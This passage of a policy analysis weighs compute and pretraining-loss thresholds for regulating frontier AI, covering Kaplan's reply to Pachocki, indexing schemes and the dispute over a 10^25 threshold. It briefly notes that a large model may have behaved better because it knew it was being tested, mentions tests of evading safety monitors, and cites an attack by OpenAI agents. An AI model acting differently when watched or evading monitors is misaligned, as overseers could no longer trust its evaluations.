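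Pachocki acknowledges several problems with his proposal. Labs' figures are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger, nobody knows how low loss can go, and the measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and praised OpenAI for sharing its data, but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

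The first is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. The table gives some of Kaplan's examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the OpenAI losses can't be compared with the Claude ones.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
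| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

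Someone who tracked OpenAI's progress by loss would have underestimated it at first and overestimated it later. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although scores on the Epoch index rose faster than before for much of that time. In 2026 loss began to fall several times faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the index.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers don't pay for low loss, and changes such as a different training schedule can raise it without harming the finished product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. They think auditors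 would notice anything so crude, though it may be unclear whether subtler changes count as cheating. They are less worried about comparisons between labs, since a third party could build a shared test sample fairly easily.

The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining might push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers less safe. The evidence that they are less safe is thin. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four recent models, and the scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But Kaplan concedes that the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason. The examples in the table are a much stronger objection.

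These are mostly arguments against using loss as a limit, and Kaplan would still use it as an early warning. A developer has less reason to distort a number that carries no legal consequence. The OpenAI curve has a more basic gap as a measure of algorithmic efficiency, because it plots loss against release date rather than compute. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. If the companies published the compute behind each point, the curves would give the best available estimate of efficiency gains in pretraining.

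### Ways to use an estimate

A regulator with a decent estimate could use it in several ways, and some alternatives need no estimate at all.

| Approach | How it works | Who favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Officials reconsider the threshold on fixed dates | Sastry and colleagues; California's SB 53 | The threshold drifts between reviews, and officials may not act |
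| Automatic indexing | A formula lowers the threshold as efficiency rises | Some commentators on Biden's order | Errors in the assumed rate compound |
| Relative threshold | The threshold follows the leading developers | SB 53's review criteria | It can rise past models that are already dangerous |
| Capability tests | Scores decide which duties apply | Kaplan | Results arrive after training |
| Developer size | Revenue or spending decides who has duties | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, in part | A small developer may train a dangerous model |

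**Scheduled review.** Between reviews, the threshold becomes too high by the factor by which efficiency has improved. If efficiency triples every year and reviews are yearly, the threshold is at most three times too high. If efficiency improves 10 times a year and reviews are every two years, it can be 100 times too high. Officials can allow for this by setting the threshold low at the start of each period, but they need the legal power to lower it, and the laws differ on who has that power.

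**Automatic indexing.** A law could assume that efficiency improves by some factor each year and divide the threshold by that factor. This removes the need for officials to act, which is attractive after the Nuclear Suppliers Group's long silence, but the law has to assume the right factor. Suppose it starts at 10²⁶ operations and assumes gains of 3 times a year, while the true figure is 10:

- After two years, the law's threshold is 10²⁶ / 3² = 1.1 × 10²⁵.
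- The capability now takes 10²⁶ / 10² = 10²⁴.
- The threshold is therefore (10/3)² ≈ 11 times too high.

If the law assumed that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 10 a year and the true figure were 3, the threshold would be 11 times too low after two years and would cover many models that legislators meant to leave alone. The published uncertainty is wider than that. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the most capable models was a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. After two years, a threshold indexed to the central estimate could be 69 times too high or 36 times too low.

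Much of this error comes from indexing to a forecast. Governments that link pensions to inflation normally use prices that statisticians have already measured. An AI regulator could similarly measure the least compute needed to reach a reference score each year, and adjust the threshold in proportion to the change. Errors would stop accumulating, although the threshold would still lag by the time it took to collect the data. Developers would also have a reason to hide their most efficient models, since including them in the measurement would tighten the law by lowering the threshold.

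A relative threshold might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Ordinary models would fall below the threshold as the largest runs grew, which suits people who want to regulate only the leading companies. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes the good objection that raising the threshold this way leaves only the largest firms covered, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with far less compute. The essay also argues that the law would add little because the largest firms already test their models carefully, but this argument is weaker after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

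A regulator who adjusts the threshold to follow the largest runs also assumes that those runs produce the best models. McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models casts doubt on that assumption. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer might remain at the frontier indefinitely without any single run above 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan proposes combining a general capability index applied after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan argues that a general index is hard to cheat on, because a developer who wants a low score has to weaken the product or lie. The index works less well for narrow dangers, because a company could probably suppress a model's knowledge of pathogens during a test without losing many customers.

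Test conditions also affect the results. In Anthropic's comparison, the Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and the OpenAI models in their public one. A regulator would have to specify the configuration and how much computation a model could use on each answer.

Better algorithms don't erode a threshold based on a developer's size, such as its revenue, but such a threshold measures the developer's ability to pay for compliance and not the danger of its models. Hyperdimensional points out that compute is a cost, so companies try to use less of it even without a legal reason to. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow, even though American law applies stricter rules to those with more capital. Similarly, few companies would turn down revenue to avoid writing a safety framework.

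A law could also count all of a company's compute. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but companies now use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company-wide total would include these uses and would be harder to reduce by splitting up the work. The law would need rules like Westover and Sheffield's to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

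### The dispute over 10²⁵

The most concrete proposal to lower a threshold comes from Anthropic. In June 2026 it published a policy framework that called for government power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Politico obtained a draft bill based on the framework and published the text on 16 October. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a company spokesperson confirmed that the bill represents proposals Anthropic had been making to legislators since June. The draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems.

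凤凰网 describes the proposal as a lower compute threshold for large developers. As described, it combines two of the approaches above: the size test exempts small companies, and the lower threshold covers efficient models from large ones. Anthropic argues for it by pointing out that California's threshold misses most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. A threshold of 10²⁵ would presumably include many of them, though perhaps not all.

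David Sacks criticised the draft in October and returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that the rules would cover smaller firms and independent developers whose models are less capable. Compliance has fixed costs, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one, so the law could protect the leading companies from competition.

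This disagreement is partly about facts. EconoTimes puts leading frontier models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵. If Anthropic's disclosure is accurate, most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations and may not exceed the threshold at all. Other companies' largest runs may well be near 10²⁷, but nobody has published the totals needed to confirm this.

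The rest depends on how the law defines a large developer. With a test like California's $500 million in yearly revenue, a start-up could train a model above 10²⁵ without taking on the heavier duties, and most of Sacks's objection would no longer apply. It would still partly apply to established software companies, which can easily exceed that revenue and may soon be able to afford such a training run while remaining far behind the frontier. A higher revenue threshold, or a threshold based on AI spending, would exempt more of them.

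Anthropic has mixed commercial interests in the outcome. A lower threshold would cover more of its own models, but also more of its rivals', and Anthropic can afford compliance staff. The law's requirements matter more than its coverage, and those in the draft look convenient for the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, and the government would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model.

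Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out" over safety. Anthropic has told legislators it will rewrite the part about state laws because the wording was not precise enough. These are good reasons to be suspicious of the bill, but they have little bearing on the compute figure, which a legislature could adopt with much stricter duties.

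### Whether tracking is worth the trouble

The case against tracking efficiency is that regulators care about capability and can test for it. An efficiency index would then be a laborious way to correct compute as a poor proxy for capability, when regulators could stop using the proxy. Hyperdimensional would drop compute as a trigger for regulating models and focus on standards and testing, keeping at most some reporting requirements for the largest training runs. Kaplan also considers a model's total compute a much worse guide to its ability than its loss.

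Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. A statute that used a precise figure such as 4.7 would make a contested research result look like a fact, and developers would hire experts to contest it. Regulators would also need data that companies don't want to give every time they changed the index.

The usual reply is that a developer knows before training how much compute it will use, but not what the model will be able to do. So only a measure like compute can trigger a rule that has to apply from the start of training, such as a requirement to secure the model's weights.

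This reply is weaker than it used to be. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the shift from pretraining to methods such as reasoning, which makes planned compute a poorer guide to what the finished model will do. Loss partly makes up for this, because the developer can measure it after pretraining and before most of the reinforcement learning. A regulator could use planned compute to decide whom to watch, loss to revise its expectations partway through, and tests to decide what the finished model requires.

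If compute only decides which models get tested, the regulator doesn't need to know the rate of progress very precisely. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the next review is two years away, and the compute required plausibly falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover the faster rate for the whole period. If the slower rate were correct, the threshold would still be 11 times too low at the end, and large developers would have tested some harmless models unnecessarily. That is probably acceptable for a rule that only requires a test, but it would be harder to defend for a rule that prohibited training.
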